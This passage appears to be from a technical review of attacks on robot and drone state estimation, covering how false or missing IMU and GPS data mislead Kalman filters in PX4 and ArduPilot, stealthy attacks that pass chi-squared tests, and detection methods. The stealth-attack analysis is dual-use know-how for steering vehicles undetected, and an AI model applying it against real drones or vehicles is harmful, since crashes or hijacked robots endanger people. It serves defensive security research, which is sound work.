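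With a bias of 1° per second and a time constant of 10 s, the rotation adds up to 10°. That much tilt produces a sideways acceleration of about 1.7 m/s². This calculation leaves out the filter's direct corrections to attitude, which would reduce the tilt. But it shows that even with a correct bias estimate, the autopilot still has to level the drone and bring it back.

The learned correction can also cause an error. If the injected bias stops after the filter has learned it, the autopilot keeps subtracting a bias that no longer exists, and the drone turns the other way until the filter unlearns it.

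A constant bias is therefore a poor way to steer a drone over a long distance. Han and Kim used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to train a policy that varied the bias during the flight. The policy received the drone's position, attitude and motion but no data from inside the filter, so it had to allow for the filter's adaptation without observing it. The simulated drones started 220 m from their target.

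| How the bias was chosen | Runs | Within 10 m horizontally | Within 10 m including height |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed from the starting direction | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| Recalculated from position and heading | 24 | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Learned policy | 1,200 | 85.1% | 59.1% |

The headline figure of 85.1% largely excludes height, which a gyroscope bias can barely control. It also includes any drone that enters the target area, even one that then overshoots.

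The third and fourth rows give the best evidence that adaptation matters, because both methods responded to the drone's position. The simpler method had only 24 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 40%, but even 40% is far below 85%. The learned policy also had more information, including speed and attitude, so its advantage can't all be due to anticipating the filter. In one successful run that Han and Kim plot, the filter's bias estimates stayed close to zero throughout, which fits their explanation.

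The same policy worked on ArduPilot without retraining, with success rates between 54.2% and 87.5% on nine types of aircraft. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so the differences between aircraft are uncertain. Overall, though, the results support the claim that the weakness comes from a design the two autopilots share, not from a bug in PX4. Built-in failsafes activated in about a fifth of the PX4 runs but did not stop the attack.

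### What the field flights tested

Han and Kim then flew two models of quadrotor outdoors, in gusts of up to 7.9 m/s. In all seven flights, the drone entered a target area with a 10 m radius, centred about 52 m away, after an average of 14 seconds. These flights show that the delay between control and correction exists on real aircraft. However, seven successes in seven flights are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 60%.

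Han and Kim emulated the injection with software on the drone, which added the chosen bias to the gyroscope readings in response to radio commands. The attack as described requires someone to track the drone from outside. Han and Kim had no tracking equipment, so for these flights they trained a separate policy that took its observations from the drone's own sensors. They call their results an upper bound on how well a drone can be steered and do not present them as a complete physical attack.

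Emulation is a reasonable way to study the filter, which receives the same numbers either way, but it assumes a very simple error. Sound that shakes a gyroscope might also shake the accelerometer beside it, and the filter responds to accelerometer errors much sooner. Real interference might also be weaker or stronger than intended, or leave a bias when it stops. Han and Kim added tracking errors, delays and lost commands in simulation, and the success rate was 87.2%, slightly higher than without them. They did not model leftover bias or tracking that gets worse with distance.

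According to Erba and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, the flight controller on Han and Kim's drones has two IMUs. Han and Kim also do not say whether the false bias reached both. The result would be stronger evidence against the autopilot's safeguards if the bias reached only one.

### When data is missing or late

Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuSense*, studied a different kind of interference. They changed the settings of IMUs so that the sensors reported less often or stopped measuring, without choosing the values that the filter received. On flight controllers running ArduPilot, the results depended on the IMU:

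- One IMU sent nothing, and the filter stopped running altogether, because ArduPilot updates its estimate when IMU data arrives.
- Another kept sending a constant, impossible value. The filter accepted it and calculated that the drone was flipping over while it lay on a table.
- A third sent constant values and also responded more slowly, which reduced the filter's update rate from 400 to 100 times a second.

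The researchers then reproduced these effects for one second at a time in simulated flights at a height of 50 m, with 11 flights for each condition.

| Data received during the interruption | ArduPilot's failsafe | Outcome | Largest average deviation along one axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading repeated | Triggered after 5.0 s | All landed | 16.7 m |
| Constant default value | Triggered after 1.2 s | All crashed | 39.7 m |
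| Missing | Never triggered | All crashed | 138.1 m |

The order of severity is more credible than the distances. The drones with missing data crashed after 4.2 s, so a deviation of 138 m implies an average speed of about 33 m/s relative to the planned path. The researchers also had to imitate missing data by slowing the sensor down, because their simulator could not advance without readings. In another test, with a different constant value, they infer a crash from 50 m after 0.74 s, although free fall from that height takes more than three seconds. They left that test out of their main results because the log was incomplete. A small real drone also crashed when they suspended its IMU, so the danger isn't limited to the simulator.

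They also trained a policy to choose when to interrupt the IMU. In simulation, the policy turned the drone left or right without triggering the failsafe, and the paper reports deviations of more than 30 m. This shows that the timing of interruptions alone can influence a drone's direction. The paper gives sample flight paths but no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliable the control is.

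The gate can test a noisy reading but not a missing one. When GPS data is missing, however, P grows, as it did when Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani withheld detections. Erba and colleagues cite earlier work showing that P can grow without limit when too many measurements are lost at random. The filter then performs badly, but the large P at least shows that its estimate is uncertain.

Missing IMU data can remove even that warning. The prediction step adds the process noise covariance Q to the error covariance P, so P stops growing if prediction stops. The estimate and the test values then stay the same while the drone keeps moving, and a failsafe that relies on those values gets no new information.

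Late data creates an error that depends on the robot's motion. If a GPS reading is 0.2 s late and the filter treats it as current, a robot travelling at 10 m/s receives a position 2 m behind the true one. This error equals the GPS standard deviation in the running example, but it acts as a bias until the robot stops. A larger R would make the filter give the sensor less weight without correcting the delay. PX4's stored data corrects only delays that its designers or users have specified.

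### Rejecting a sensor and starting again

Both autopilots turn the gate into a test ratio, which compares an innovation with the largest one the gate allows. The filter rejects a measurement if its ratio is above 1. In the running example, a GPS innovation of 2 m against a limit of 4.4 m gives a ratio of about 0.46. According to PX4's documentation, ratios should be below 0.5 in normal flight, with occasional spikes.

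ArduPilot also uses these ratios to decide when to abandon a flight. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the failsafe triggers when any two of the compass, position and velocity ratios stay above a threshold for one second. In modes that depend on GPS, the default response is to land. A lower threshold shortens the distance a drone can fly off course, but it may force a landing during an aggressive manoeuvre.

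While the filter rejects GPS, the filter's uncertainty grows and its gate widens. ArduPilot's *GPS Failsafe and Glitch Protection* describes this as a widening circle around the predicted position.

If ArduPilot keeps rejecting GPS readings, usually for about seven seconds, it resets its position and velocity to the GPS values. For position, this is like setting the gain to 1 for a reading that the gate has repeatedly rejected. The reset makes sense if the IMU caused the disagreement, as in Han and Kim's experiment, where GPS was accurate throughout. If the GPS position is false, the reset moves the estimate to that false position.

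PX4 lets the user choose between these assumptions. Its default mode treats GPS as generally reliable and resets to it after a timeout if no other source of position is available. According to the documentation, switching on faulty GPS mid-flight in this mode will reset the vehicle's estimated position to the false one. A second mode, intended for places where GPS may stay unavailable, avoids a reset while the filter has another source of position or velocity, such as a camera that tracks the ground. If either the horizontal position or the altitude from GPS drifts, this second mode stops using both. Neither mode can detect false GPS data at start-up, when the filter has no earlier position to compare it with.

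ArduPilot can also clip a large innovation to the gate's limit instead of rejecting it. In the running example, a GPS innovation of 10 m would then move the estimate by 0.9 m, whereas rejection would leave it unchanged. Clipping helps a drone with a poor receiver keep its position, but according to the documentation, it makes the filter more susceptible to GPS errors.

### Running several filters at once

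The IMU drives the prediction, so no gate inside a single filter can replace a bad IMU. Both autopilots can run several filters in parallel to address this. In ArduPilot, each filter, or lane, has its own IMU, and one lane controls the vehicle. ArduPilot's *EKF3 Affinity and Lane Switching* explains that the autopilot builds up an error score from each lane's innovations and switches when another lane has performed sufficiently better. PX4 can run a filter for every combination of IMU and magnetometer and select the most consistent one. By default, though, it runs only one filter and chooses the sensors before their data reaches it. According to PX4's documentation, this protects against loss of data but not against inaccurate data.

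Lane switching is subject to the delay that Han and Kim measured, because a false gyroscope reading has to disturb the innovations before it can worsen the lane's score, and the difference in scores then has to build up. Comparing gyroscopes directly avoids the wait for GPS. With three or more IMUs, PX4 can use the median to isolate a faulty one sooner, but with only two, a comparison would reveal a disagreement without showing which gyroscope was wrong. Neither method helps if the same interference reaches every IMU on the board.

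Parallel lanes offer less protection against false GPS data. By default, all ArduPilot lanes use the same GPS receiver, so they all receive the same false position. Users can assign different receivers to different lanes, and in ArduPilot's simulations this let the autopilot switch away from a receiver with a noisy velocity signal. A constant or slowly growing position error is harder to catch this way. Once a lane's position estimate has shifted to match the error, its score may be no worse than that of a lane with an accurate receiver. PX4 uses only one GPS receiver at a time. It chooses between two based on the user's preference and the quality of each fix, without comparing their positions.

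Erba and colleagues' results suggest a simpler check, which is to see whether the sensor's settings have changed. ArduPilot's developers told the researchers that the autopilot already does this for some sensors, to catch the effects of brief power failures. However, the check runs only when new data arrives, so it misses a sensor that has stopped sending data. The researchers propose running the check on its own schedule, which would add traffic to the connection that carries the sensor readings.

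## How much error can an attacker cause without failing the filter's own test?

The gates, failsafes and lane scores described above all test a filter by its innovations, because the robot doesn't know its true position and so can't check the estimate against it. A chi-squared test can use the gate's d² for a single reading or sum it over several. If the model is correct and nobody interferes, innovations of normal size are good evidence that the estimate is as accurate as P indicates. An attacker who controls the readings can make this evidence misleading by choosing readings that produce innovations of normal size but pull the estimate the wrong way.

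Engineers can measure a test's false alarm rate on ordinary data, but the rate of missed attacks is harder to estimate because representative attack data is scarce, as *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) points out. Control theorists have therefore tried to calculate how much error an attacker could cause while passing the test.

### Innovations with the right distribution

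Guo, Shi and colleagues, in *Optimal Linear Cyber-Attack on Remote State Estimation*, proposed an attack that replaces each innovation ν with

$$\tilde\nu = T\nu + b$$

where T is a number (or a matrix, if there are several sensors) and b is independent Gaussian noise with zero mean and variance L. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018) explain in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* why a chi-squared test does not react. The false innovation has a variance of T²S + L. If this equals S, the false innovations have the same distribution as genuine ones, and the alarm rate stays the same.

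The damage comes from the relationship between the innovation and the filter's actual error. If e⁻ is the true state minus the prediction, the error variance after an update is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e^-) + K^2S - 2K\,\mathrm{Cov}(e^-,\tilde\nu)$$

The test constrains only the second term. The third depends on the true state, which the filter cannot observe. Genuine innovations tend to point towards the true state, so the covariance is positive and the update reduces the error. If T is −1 and b is zero, every correction keeps its size but reverses direction.

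For a single state that shrinks by a factor a at each step, Guo, Shi and colleagues give the resulting error variance in *Consequence Analysis of Innovation-based Integrity Attacks with Side Information*. When the sensor measures the state directly, it is

$$\tilde P_k = a^2\tilde P_{k-1} + Q + (1-2T)K^2S$$

Suppose a = 0.9 and Q = R = 1. Without an attack, the filter settles at a gain of about 0.60, an innovation variance of 2.48 and an error variance of 0.60. Reversing the sign of every innovation leaves every ν² unchanged, so the test statistic is the same at each step, even if the test adds up several readings. The error variance rises to

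$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.886}{1 - 0.81} \approx 19.3$$

The filter would be more accurate with no sensor than under this attack. Without one, its estimate would stay at zero and its error variance would be 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. The attack pushes the error variance above that level after two readings, while the filter still reports a variance of 0.60.

*On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor* (Bai and Gupta) describes another attack that leaves the distribution unchanged. The attacker simulates a second system with the same dynamics and noise, and sends its measurements in place of the real ones. The filter tracks the simulated system correctly, but its estimate is unrelated to the real system's state. In the worked example, the error variance is 9.9. The attacker needs to know the model but does not need to observe the real state or measurements.

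### From a network link to a robot

These results come from research on remote estimation, in which a sensor with its own processor sends data over a network to an estimator. The attacker can read and change everything the sensor sends. If the sensor computes the innovations before sending them, the attacker only has to reverse their signs in transit. If it sends raw measurements, *Consequence Analysis* shows that the attacker can achieve the same result, but must run a copy of the filter to convert between measurements and innovations.

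On most robots, the filter computes the innovations itself after the raw measurements arrive, so someone who interferes with a GPS receiver by radio has no message to intercept. To reverse a GPS innovation of 2 m, they would have to shift the reading by 4 m in the opposite direction. They would also need to know the innovation before the filter used it, including the part caused by the receiver's random error.

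Adding white noise without seeing the readings cannot preserve the distribution, because it raises the variance of the innovations.

Counterfeit GPS signals replace the genuine position, so they are closer to the simulated-system attack. But Bai and Gupta's attacker replaces the readings from the start, before the filter has used any genuine ones. If the attacker in the worked example switched to a simulated system later, the first innovation after the switch would have a variance of about 10 instead of 2.5. On a robot, the simulated journey would also have to match the motion the IMU recorded.

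An uncorrupted second sensor also makes the attack harder to hide. With a prediction variance of 1 m², reversing only the GPS innovation changes its covariance with the LiDAR innovation from +1 to −1 m². Each sensor still passes its own test at that reading, but the average joint d² rises from 2 to 2.44. *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020) confirms more generally that the linear attack changes the innovation distribution when a few sensors are safe.

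### When the error can grow without limit

The error in the worked example stops growing at 19.3 because the state tends to return to zero. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies "perfectly attackable" systems, in which an attacker can make the error as large as they like while keeping the probability of an alarm below a chosen level.

According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the result in *Strategies to Inject Spoofed Measurement Data to Mislead Kalman Filter*, the motion matrix F must have an unstable eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors that keeps its proportions from one step to the next, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows. The attacker must also be able to push the estimate in the direction of the unstable eigenvalue's eigenvector through the corrupted sensors, and the resulting error must not appear in any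 uncorrupted sensor's measurements. On their website, Mo and Sinopoli warn that the published proof of this theorem is wrong, although the statement is correct, and link to a corrected sketch.

The condition also depends on the uncorrupted sensors. If an attacker corrupts only a car's GPS, a growing position error would still appear in the innovations of LiDAR localisation, which also measures position. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2020) summarises the condition in terms of the compromised sensors alone, which could wrongly suggest that corrupting GPS is enough because GPS measures position.

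The reason for the eigenvalue condition becomes clearer if we write the attack in terms of the innovations. Let e_k again be the difference between the corrupted estimate and the estimate without an attack, and let Δν_k be the change in the innovation. Subtracting the two filters gives

$$e_k = F e_{k-1} + K\,\Delta\nu_k$$

The earlier equation for e_k contained the factor (I − KH), which reduced old errors at every update. That factor is missing here because the attacker adjusts the false readings to cancel the filter's corrections. The motion model alone then determines how the old error changes. If F is 1.1, as it might be for a robot that falls over without active balancing, an error of 1 cm grows to 10 m in 73 readings with no further change in the innovations.

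Position obtained by adding up motion is a borderline case because its eigenvalue is exactly 1, so an old error neither grows nor shrinks. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) note in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* that whether such systems diverge depends on the structure of F. In Bai and Gupta's one-dimensional examples, the error becomes unbounded at an eigenvalue of 1.

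The running example with GPS alone shows how this happens. Reversing every innovation adds 0.8 m² to the error variance at each reading. After 100 readings, the standard deviation of the error is about 9 m, compared with 4.6 m if the robot had simply ignored GPS. An attacker can also shift the average innovation, as the slow ramp does. With F = 1, the error is the gain times the sum of all the changes:

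$$e_n = K\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta\nu_k$$

A 10 m error therefore requires innovation changes that add up to 50 m. If the attacker spreads these evenly over 1,000 readings, each change is 0.05 m, and the test's alarm rate rises from 5% to about 5.01%.

*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in vehicles. An error chosen in advance leaves the covariance unchanged and shifts only the mean. The paper also points out that the vehicle's true state diverges, as in the FusionRipper tests that included steering.

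Wheel encoders make a fast drift easier to notice but do not limit its final size. Limiting the size requires an uncorrupted position sensor whose readings the filter still accepts.

*Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) shows that authenticating sensor messages only from time to time can also prevent a stealthy attacker from causing unlimited error in a Kalman filter. In the worked example, a single genuine reading received late in the sign-reversal attack would exceed the 5% threshold about 46% of the time. However, message authentication only proves that nobody changed the data after it left the sensor. If counterfeit radio signals cause a GPS receiver to calculate a false position, the receiver will authenticate that position.

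The error can grow without limit even in some stable systems. Khazraei and Pajic showed this for a different kind of estimator, which looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain the data. They assumed bounded noise and an attacker who could corrupt any number of sensors.

### Stealth against any detector

A chi-squared test is only one way to examine innovations. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, defined stealth in a way that covers every possible detector. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector does better than guessing. It is ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its rate of missed attacks below a fixed limit can reduce its false alarm probability faster than about

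$$e^{-\varepsilon k}$$

after k readings. A smaller ε means that the defender needs more data. If ε is 0.01, the best detector needs roughly 690 readings to bring the false alarm probability down to one in a thousand. If ε is 0.1, it needs about 69.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and an ε-stealthy attack can add at most ε of divergence per reading on average. One part of the divergence measures how far each innovation departs from its distribution without an attack, and the other measures how well past innovations predict the next one. Genuine innovations are independent over time, so a detector can look for either kind of change.

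The analysis covers an attacker who alters the commands sent to the motors (the actuation channel) but leaves the sensor readings unaltered. Any extra error in the estimate then increases the variance of the innovations, so a strictly stealthy attacker cannot cause any. In the worked example, the bound allows the variance of the prediction error to rise from 1.48 to at most 2.01 when ε is 0.01, and to at most 3.40 when ε is 0.1.

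This reassuring conclusion does not apply to attacks on sensors. Sign reversal is strictly stealthy, yet it raises the same prediction variance to 16.6. False measurements can keep the error from showing up in the innovations, which false commands cannot do if the sensor data is unaltered.

The shift of 0.05 m per innovation has an ε of 0.00025. Even a detector given the attack's start time and exact offset would catch it only about 17% of the time after 1,000 readings, at a 5% false alarm rate. Spreading the same 10 m error over more readings makes detection harder, because the total divergence is inversely proportional to the length of the attack. This does not help an attacker who has only a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues point out that ε-stealth describes long-run behavior, so it is a poor guide to short attacks.

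*Worst-case stealthy innovation-based linear attack on remote state estimation* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) uses the same divergence to study attacks on sensor measurements sent over a wireless network.

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) concludes that attacks on the state may be undetectable through the innovations, while attacks on the observations alone are always detectable. This seems to contradict the results above, but the conclusion relies on a condition for errors fixed in advance, which must change the mean of the innovations if they affect the estimate at all. Sign reversal depends on the readings and can leave the whole distribution of the innovations unchanged. A detectable attack can also take a long time to detect, as the shift of 0.05 m shows.

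### No alarms, or the usual number

Hashemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on a chi-squared detector. A zero-alarm attack keeps every innovation at or below the threshold. A hidden attack produces alarms at the usual false alarm rate.

An absence of alarms can be suspicious. With a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of 100 consecutive readings without an alarm is only 0.6%. With a threshold that gives a 0.1% false alarm rate, the chance is about 90%, so an attack that triggers no alarms would be much harder to notice.

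A hidden attack avoids this clue, and in Hashemi and colleagues' system it can in theory cause unlimited error even when the system is stable, because the filter still uses readings that trigger the detector's alarm. If an attacker has to trigger alarms 5% of the time to stay hidden, they can make those readings as large as they like. A robot's gate removes this advantage if it rejects every reading above the threshold.

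An attacker can keep the alarm rate normal much more easily than it can keep every property of the innovations normal. Bai and Gupta derived the largest error possible when each innovation has the distribution it would have without an attack, but successive innovations may depend on each other. In the worked example, these innovations change slowly, with a correlation of about 0.99 between each one and the next. The table compares this attack with sign reversal and with an attack that holds every innovation at the 5% threshold.

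| False innovations | Alarm rate of a 5% test on single readings | Mean squared error | What could expose the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversed | 5% | 19.3 | Another source of information about the state |
| Each one normal, but related over time | 5% | 99 | Correlation between successive innovations |
| Constant, at the threshold | 0% | 346 | No alarms, and innovations that never change |

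Guo and colleagues proved that sign reversal is the worst linear attack that uses only the current innovation. An attacker who also uses past information can cause about five times as much squared error without changing the alarm rate of a test on single readings, so the 19.3 figure is not a limit on what can pass a chi-squared test. A detector that checked the innovations for correlation over time would have a good chance of finding this stronger attack, but it would find nothing unusual in sign-reversed innovations.

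### How much this matters for real robots

The theorems assume a very capable attacker. Hashemi and colleagues assume theirs has perfect knowledge of the system, the filter, the control inputs, the measurements and the detector, and can read and change every sensor at every step. They compare planning for this attacker to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. A system that can withstand such an attacker can withstand weaker ones, but a system's failure against it is little evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

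An attacker who has taken over a robot's internal network might have most of this access, but one interfering from outside usually would not. The physical experiments described earlier suggest that even producing the intended false reading on time is difficult from outside.

Small mistakes would not necessarily reveal an attacker, though. If the variance of the false innovations were 20% too large, the alarm rate of a 5% test would rise only to about 7.4%. Even an attacker with a poor estimate of the genuine innovations could do serious damage. With T = −0.5 and enough added noise to restore the normal variance, the error variance in the worked example is 14.6, about three quarters of the worst case.

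Defenders have imperfect models too. Real innovations seldom follow the theoretical distribution exactly, as the campus GPS recordings showed, and engineers who widen the gate to tolerate this also let an attacker cause more error without failing the test.

An attacker can cause harm without meeting the strongest assumptions, which are necessary only to leave the distribution perfectly unchanged. A slow ramp needs no knowledge of individual readings, and FusionRipper succeeded without access to the filter's internal values.

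## Which methods detect injected noise, and how well do they work?

A gate tests each reading by itself, so it can miss an error that stays small at every step. For example, in a filter that uses only GPS, the ramp of 0.1 m per reading shifts the innovations by only 0.5 m, while their usual standard deviation is about 2.2 m. A detector needs more evidence to find this kind of attack, such as a longer series of innovations, a comparison between sensors or a model of how the robot moves. An attacker who can reproduce the usual distribution of the innovations will still defeat any test that uses only innovations, but most injected noise is too crude to do this.

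### Adding up innovations

Averaging makes a small offset easier to detect. If one innovation has variance S, the mean of n independent innovations has a standard error of √(S/n). With S = 5 m² and n = 100, the standard error is 0.22 m, so an offset of 0.5 m puts the mean about 2.2 standard errors from zero. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect it about 61% of the time. During those 100 readings, however, the false position drifts by 10 m and the estimate follows it.

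Many detectors sum the squares instead. Haydon and Brashar, in *A Monitor for Correlated Kalman Filter Innovations*, call this a sequence monitor:

$$\Lambda_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{k=1}^{L}\nu_k^\top S_k^{-1}\nu_k$$

Without an attack, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with LM degrees of freedom, where L is the number of steps and M is the number of measurements at each step. Squaring discards the sign of each innovation, which is the main clue to a steady offset, although Haydon and Brashar describe the sum as effective against small biases. In the example, the sum of 100 squares averages 100 without the ramp and 105 with it, with a standard deviation of about 14. A 5% test would detect the ramp only about 10% of the time.

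The sum of squares is better at finding white noise, which makes every square larger on average. If an adversary adds white noise with a variance of 4 m², doubling the variance of the GPS readings, a 5% test on single readings flags only about 15% of them. A test on the sum of 20 squares detects the noise about two thirds of the time.

In *Kalman Filter Based Secure State Estimation and Individual Attacked Sensor Detection*, Basiri, Thistle and colleagues present a detector that identifies which sensor is corrupted. For each sensor, it compares the average squared innovation over a rolling window with the variance the filter expects. A longer window makes the test more accurate but slower. In a simulated power grid, the detector found almost all the corrupted sensors even when the injected noise was about as large as the sensors' own. That noise was random and independent over time, so the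 result is only weak evidence of how well the detector would find slow drifts.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the sign and does not need a fixed window. It adds up the innovations in units of their standard deviation and subtracts a small allowance κ at each step:

$$C_k = \max\left(0,\; C_{k-1} + \frac{\nu_k}{\sqrt{S}} - \kappa\right)$$

Under ordinary noise, the allowance κ keeps returning the sum to zero. A persistent offset larger than κ makes the sum climb until it passes a threshold and triggers an alarm. A second sum, with the sign of ν reversed, detects offsets in the other direction. Designers usually set κ to half the offset they want to detect.

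The table shows how lowering the false alarm rate lengthens the detection delay for the 0.5 m offset, at ten readings a second. The figures are for one of the two sums and come from a standard approximation. The delay starts when the offset reaches its full size.

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Drift of the false position during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3.3 s | 3.3 m |
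| 100 s | 9.7 s | 9.7 m |
| 17 min | 18 s | 18 m |
| 2.8 h | 27 s | 27 m |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer makes the delay only about eight times longer, but even the shortest delay in the table is too long for a car that leaves its lane after a sideways error of 0.9 m. More accurate sensors shorten the delay considerably, because the number of readings needed is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio of the offset to the standard deviation. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 monitor that accumulates small discrepancies between GPS and inertial navigation and can detect slow, centimetre-level deviations in less than a minute.

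CUSUM can miss a constant bias if the filter absorbs it first. Without a second position sensor, a 2 m GPS bias adds only about 4.5 standard deviations to the innovations, summed over all readings, while the threshold in the second row of the table is about 14. If the filter also receives accurate LiDAR readings, the GPS innovations keep an offset of 1.6 m, and the same test detects it in about 22 readings on average.

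### Correlations between innovations

A detector can also calculate the correlation between successive innovations, which should be within about 0.2 of zero for a series of 100 innovations. This test would expose the slowly changing innovations described in the previous section, but not the ramp, whose 0.5 m offset raises the correlation by only about 0.05.

Another check looks for correlations between sensors at the same moment. Haydon and Brashar propose a "sphericity monitor" for this. It first normalises the innovations so that, if the model is right, each has a variance of 1 and none is correlated with another. It then calculates their sample covariance Σ̂ over L steps. Their test statistic simplifies to

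$$\Lambda = L\left(\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma - \ln\det\hat\Sigma - M\right)$$

This statistic is zero when Σ̂ is the identity matrix and grows as the variances move away from 1 or the correlations move away from 0. Without an attack, it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M(M + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, provided L is at least about five times M.

In each of 100,000 simulated trials, Haydon and Brashar drew 100 pairs of values with a correlation of 0.5. The sphericity monitor detected the correlation in 99% of trials, while the single-reading test and the sequence monitor each detected it in less than 2%. In a second simulation, a receiver measured its distance from two satellites once a second. The errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.9, which the filter's model did not include. By 26 seconds, the sphericity monitor had raised an alarm in all 100 runs.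 The sequence monitor was above its limit in about 6% of runs at any given time.

The same statistic could detect someone reversing the sign of GPS innovations while LiDAR is accurate. With the covariances from the running example, Λ would on average cross its 5% threshold after about a dozen readings. But a constant bias shared by both sensors has no lasting effect on the innovations, so the monitor would miss it.

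An alarm from this monitor is also weak evidence of an attack. In the satellite simulation, the atmosphere caused the correlation, and a badly chosen R or Q can trigger the monitor too. Distinguishing an attack from an ordinary modelling error requires other information.

### Filters that each leave out a sensor

After detecting a conflict, a robot still has to find out which sensor is wrong. One approach is to run several filters in parallel, each leaving out one or more sensors. If the GPS readings are false, a filter that leaves them out should fit its remaining data better than one that leaves out an accurate sensor.

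This does not always work with two position sensors because, as with ArduPilot's lanes, a filter that uses only the false GPS fits its data well once it absorbs a constant bias. The difference is clear only when the bias begins, because the GPS position jumps while the robot's commands and motion sensors show no such movement. A third position sensor would continue to provide evidence after the jump.

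An early version for mobile robots is the detection system RIDS, which Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, tested on a small wheeled robot. Each of its filters treats one sensor as the reference and works as follows:

1. It predicts the robot's new state from the previous state and the commands sent to the wheels.
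2. It compares the prediction with the reference sensor to estimate whether the wheels carried out different commands, and corrects the prediction.
3. It updates the state with the reference sensor, then estimates the error in each of the other sensors.
4. It calculates how likely the reference reading was under this hypothesis.

RIDS selects the most likely hypothesis about which sensors are accurate, then applies a chi-squared test to the estimated errors. It reports a sensor as false after two positive results in a row. Three sensors allow seven possible combinations of accurate sensors, but detection needs only three filters, each using one sensor as its reference. Unlike a majority vote, RIDS can identify two false sensors when only one is accurate, provided their readings conflict with the predicted motion.

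RIDS was tested on a robot with wheel encoders, LiDAR and an indoor positioning system. The robot made 20 runs, 11 with attacks on its sensors or wheels and nine without. In three runs, two of the three sensors gave false data at the same time. RIDS identified the source of the interference in all 11 attacks. On average, its false positive rate was 0.86% and its false negative rate 0.97%. The mean detection delay was 0.35 s for attacks on sensors and 0.61 s for attacks on wheels.

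The results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The robot moved at about 5 cm/s, so it travelled less than 2 cm during the average delay. The false positions were sudden shifts of 7 to 10 cm, well above the smallest shift the system could detect, which was about 2 cm. The researchers also chose the detection settings using the same 20 runs, so the error rates would probably be higher in new runs.

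RIDS also requires each reference sensor, or group of sensors, to determine the robot's whole state. A magnetometer, for example, gives only heading, so it would have to share a filter with GPS. If an attacker's false data fits the predicted motion well enough, the system may raise an alarm but identify the wrong sensor as the source.

### Models of the robot's motion

Physics limits how a robot can move, and false readings may violate those limits. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always satisfies. *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) derives such invariants from a vehicle's dynamics and control program and calls them control invariants. The paper's monitor predicts how the vehicle should respond to its commands and compares this with the actual response. Applied to eleven vehicles, including quadrotors and ground rovers, it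 detected three types of attack, one of which was false sensor data.

*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) explains that the monitor adds up the differences over a time window and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The threshold has to allow for wind, friction and sensor noise. It also has to allow for changes of flight mode, because the model predicts a drone's attitude less accurately when the drone switches from cruising to landing. Attackers can make a detector less effective by adapting their attacks to it.

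A control-invariant monitor can miss even an attack developed without regard to it. Han and Kim tested their gyroscope attack against such a monitor on a simulated drone running an old version of ArduPilot. The attack reached its target in 21 of 24 flights, and the monitor detected only five of those 21 (24%). The sample is small, so the true detection rate could be from about 8% to 47%. All the detections came from three of the twelve starting directions.

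The drone's rate controller probably causes many of the misses. It responds to the false rotation as if it were real, so its commands remain consistent with the corrupted readings and the monitor has little to detect.

A better model can allow a tighter detection threshold. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, predicting the state with a nonlinear motion model and an extended Kalman filter, then applying CUSUM to the prediction errors. The dissertation *Securing Autonomous Vehicles with Robust Physical Invariants*, which also describes the system, reports that it could detect small deviations that had escaped earlier detectors because they built up gradually.

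Motion sensors can also check a position sensor. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on LiDAR localisation and a defence called ISD-SLAM. The defence compares the direction and speed of motion calculated from LiDAR with those from inertial sensors and possibly wheel odometry. It combines the two differences into one score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

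In simulations on two validation routes, the defence had a precision of 0.96 (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.97 (the share of attacks it detected). The researchers tuned the detector on different routes and kept its settings fixed, which makes the result more convincing. But they don't report detection delay or a false alarm rate, and their real-world experiment tested only the attack. The attack also caused abrupt position errors, which are easier to detect by comparing speeds than a slow drift would be.

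The comparison with inertial data worked even though two of the three LiDAR systems that the attack defeated already used an IMU. Once a filter has combined IMU data with false LiDAR data, its estimate can no longer serve as an independent check on the LiDAR. ISD-SLAM keeps a separate inertial estimate for the comparison.

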